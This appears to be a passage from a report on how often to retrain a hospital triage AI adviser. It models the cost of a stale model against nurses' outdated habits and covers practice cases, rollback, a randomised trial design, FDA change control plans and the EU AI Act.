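Let T be the number of months between updates. Each month after a retraining adds d wrong decisions per 1,000 patients because the adviser is out of date. Each update adds b at first because the nurses' habits are out of date, and this loss halves every H months as they learn. On average, the number of extra wrong decisions per 1,000 patients is

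dT/2 + bH/(0.693T)

The first term is the loss from waiting and the second is the loss from updating. The table uses d = 2, b = 6 and H = 1.

| Time between updates | Adviser out of date | Nurses' habits out of date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| 3 months | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 0.7 | 12.7 |

The best interval between updates is √(2bH/(0.693d)), or about 2.9 months. It would halve if patients changed four times as fast, and double if nurses took four times as long to adjust. The hospital can estimate d by running a retired version on current patients without showing nurses its advice. It can estimate b by looking at cases where nurses usually follow the advice and counting those that the old version got right and the update gets wrong.

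The case for waiting assumes that a monthly update breaks as much as a quarterly one. If an update broke only a third as much after a third of the time, the second column would be the same at every interval, and more frequent updates would always be better. Only damage that doesn't shrink with the interval justifies waiting. Random differences between refits do this kind of damage, so a hospital that reduces them has less reason to wait between updates.

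If the outcomes used for retraining take two months to become final, every version is already two months out of date on release. This delay adds four wrong decisions per 1,000 patients however often the hospital retrains, which is more than the 1.5 it would avoid by moving from half-yearly to quarterly retraining.

### How far each update should move

The hospital could also blend each refit with the old version, as the slow muscle decoder did. If every update moves the adviser only halfway to the new refit, the average loss from being out of date triples, from dT/2 to 3dT/2. Monthly half-steps therefore leave the adviser as far out of date, on average, as complete quarterly refits. If monthly and quarterly refits are equally noisy, each random jump is about 41% as large with half-steps, but there are three times as many jumps, so half-steps have no clear advantage here.

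A better way to limit noise is for the hospital to retrain on the past 12 months of patients, however often it updates the model. Some of that data will be older, so the hospital should compare several window lengths on past records. As in compatible retraining, it can also penalise errors the previous model did not make.

### What to tell the nurses

A message that says only "the adviser has been improved" gives nurses nothing to learn from. Before each release, the hospital could instead give them 20 practice cases where the advice has changed and show the correct answer after each one.

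In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people needed to see nearly 11 outcomes to halve the error in their estimate of an AI's accuracy. If nurses learn about changed advice at the same rate, 20 practice cases would remove about 72% of the error before the new version reaches any patients. A nurse who sees 11 outcomes a month at work would need almost two months to learn as much.

In the model, this lowers b from 6 to 1.7. The total falls from 9.7 to 3.5 with monthly updates and from 5.9 to 3.8 with quarterly ones, so the best interval becomes shorter. But at one minute per case, monthly practice takes each nurse four hours a year, while quarterly practice takes 80 minutes. Many hospitals would choose quarterly updates, since monthly ones prevent only 0.3 more wrong decisions per 1,000 patients.

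### Which records to learn from

An AI system that advises nurses should not learn from their final decisions, because they made those decisions after seeing its advice. Outcomes can also be misleading, because a correct alert looks like a false alarm when treatment prevents the problem it predicted.

The hospital can ask two senior clinicians to review a random sample of records and judge whether each patient needed treatment within an hour. The reviewers should see the later test results and treatments but not the adviser's rating or the nurse's decision. The sample must include enough patients who were told to wait, because any missed urgent cases will be in this group. Each record should also state which version of the adviser was in use, so that the developers can find and remove data affected by a faulty version.

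### When to go back

After each release, the old version should keep running for at least a month with its output hidden. The hospital can then use the reviewers' judgements to compare both versions on the same patients, and can restore the old one within minutes.

Rolling back to the previous version is also an update that nurses must adjust to. A week after release, most will still have their old habits and can return to the old version easily. With a half-life of one month, they will have made half the adjustment after a month and seven-eighths of it after three, so a rollback then would make them unlearn their new habits. The hospital should therefore roll back readily in the first two weeks. Later, unless patients are in immediate danger, it should compare the harm from the new version with the harm from another change, and it may do better to correct the fault in the next release.

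| Choice | Starting plan for the adviser | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning during use | None, with each version fixed between releases | Judgement, because outcomes arrive late and one patient says little |
| Interval | Three months | The model above, with invented numbers |
| Step size | Complete refit on a year of data, with a penalty for new errors | Experiments for the penalty, judgement for the year |
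| Notice | 20 practice cases with answers | Experiments show that feedback changes trust; judgement that this will work for updates |
| Retraining data | Labels from reviewers who can't see the advice | Simulations of hospital feedback loops |
| Rollback | Low bar for two weeks, higher afterwards | The model for the direction, judgement for the two weeks |

Experiments with muscle and mouse interfaces show that the speed of recalibration matters, but they provide no evidence on whether an adviser should change every month or every quarter.

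### A trial of the schedule

A hospital group could test the interval and the notice together by randomly assigning 24 emergency departments to four groups of six, while another six departments keep the first version for the whole year. Assigning whole departments prevents nurses on different update schedules from telling each other about changes.

| | Announced, with practice cases | Silent |
|---|---|---|
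| Monthly updates | 6 departments | 6 departments |
| Quarterly updates | 6 departments | 6 departments |

All nurses would know from the start that the adviser may change. With a silent update, they would get no message or practice cases when the new version is released. If testing reveals a dangerous new fault, the developers should withhold that version from every group rather than hide the fault from half of the groups.

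All four groups would switch to the same version at the start of each quarter, and the monthly groups would also get two versions in between. Any difference in how nurses handle the shared version would then come from how their group was updated to it. Because the groups share their training data, the trial could detect growing bias by comparing them with the six unchanged departments, but it couldn't show which schedule caused the bias.

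The model predicts that monthly updates will lead to more extra wrong decisions than quarterly ones if they are silent (9.7 against 5.9 per 1,000 patients), but slightly fewer if nurses get practice (3.5 against 3.8). Averaging over both kinds of notice would hide this reversal. Measuring the difference between the two effects as precisely as the average effect would take about four times as many departments, so 24 may be enough only if the difference is large. The analysis should also cover complete quarters, because data from just after an update would include errors from the nurses' outdated habits but miss those that arise later as the AI becomes outdated.

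This design varies the machine's update interval directly and tries to vary how fast people learn through the practice cases. Each distortion needs its own measure:

| Distortion | Measure | Result that should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Dyssynchrony | On written cases that the update broke, how much more often experienced nurses accept the wrong advice than nurses new to the adviser do | The difference has not halved before the next update, twice in a row |
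| Suppression of human input | How many more urgent patients the adviser and nurses' unaided judgements would catch in combination than the actual decisions do | The shortfall is clearly larger than in the unchanged departments, two quarters in a row |
| Amplification of human bias | The difference in urgent ratings between written cases that are identical except that one patient needs an interpreter, for nurses alone and for each version | Both the nurses' difference and the adviser's exceed their starting levels and grow over two updates |

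Experienced nurses may trust the adviser more than newcomers do. To allow for this, the researchers should include written cases that both versions get wrong and subtract the difference they find on those cases. The written cases must differ from the practice cases, because the announced groups will have seen the answers to the practice cases. The researchers measure suppression with the test of unaided judgements on a random sample of patients.

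The hospital should also stop the rollout at once, whatever the cause, if the share of urgent patients whom nurses tell to wait clearly rises. Suppose each department sees 250 urgent patients a month and nurses normally tell 10% of them to wait. Comparing the month before an update with the month after it, across six departments, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. The real chance would be lower, because this estimate ignores differences between departments and assumes that reviewers check every urgent case. The hospital should investigate any death in which the new advice may have played a part, without waiting for the statistics.

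These limits are judgements. The researchers should set them before the trial starts, because once it is under way they will be tempted to explain away a bad month.

### Approval in the United States

If the adviser counts as a medical device, the manufacturer also has to consider how regulators treat updates. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three parts:

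- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. Once it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan describes without a new application for each one. According to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the plan's methods cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

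Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance is not binding. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to state whether updates will be automatic or manual, whether they will reach every site or only some, and how often they may occur. A change that fails the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new application. The triage trial would therefore need a plan that allows monthly updates, even if the manufacturer expects to settle on quarterly ones.

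According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had authorised change control plans but no adaptive AI devices, which keep learning by themselves.

A manufacturer could write all three parts of a plan without measuring how fast nurses adjust. It can close this gap by adding a compatibility score and the results of the practice cases to its acceptance criteria.

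### Feedback loops in European law

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops, in which a model's outputs shift the data it later receives (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). It covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Under the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must design these systems to minimize the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

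Article 15(4) doesn't specify whether a system that stays fixed between scheduled retrainings "continues to learn". The provider of the triage adviser should assume that such a system does, because its advice affects the training data whether it updates continuously or on a schedule. Article 10 also requires providers to examine training data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

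The Act also has a form of advance approval. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't require a new assessment if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list these changes too. Nurses in a "silent" group could therefore look up what kinds of change to expect, though not necessarily when each one happens.

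None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Medical devices fall under the later date, according to the National Law Review, but Annex III also lists emergency patient triage. Under the amended Act, a system covered by both annexes follows the assessment procedure for its product type. The Act sets no separate starting date for it, so the provider should prepare for December 2027.

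Under Article 111, an adviser already in use by the starting date falls under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The article doesn't define a significant change, so a provider that retrains every quarter should record why each new version does or doesn't count as one. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to update an old adviser, even when its patients have changed and the nurses would be better off with a new version.
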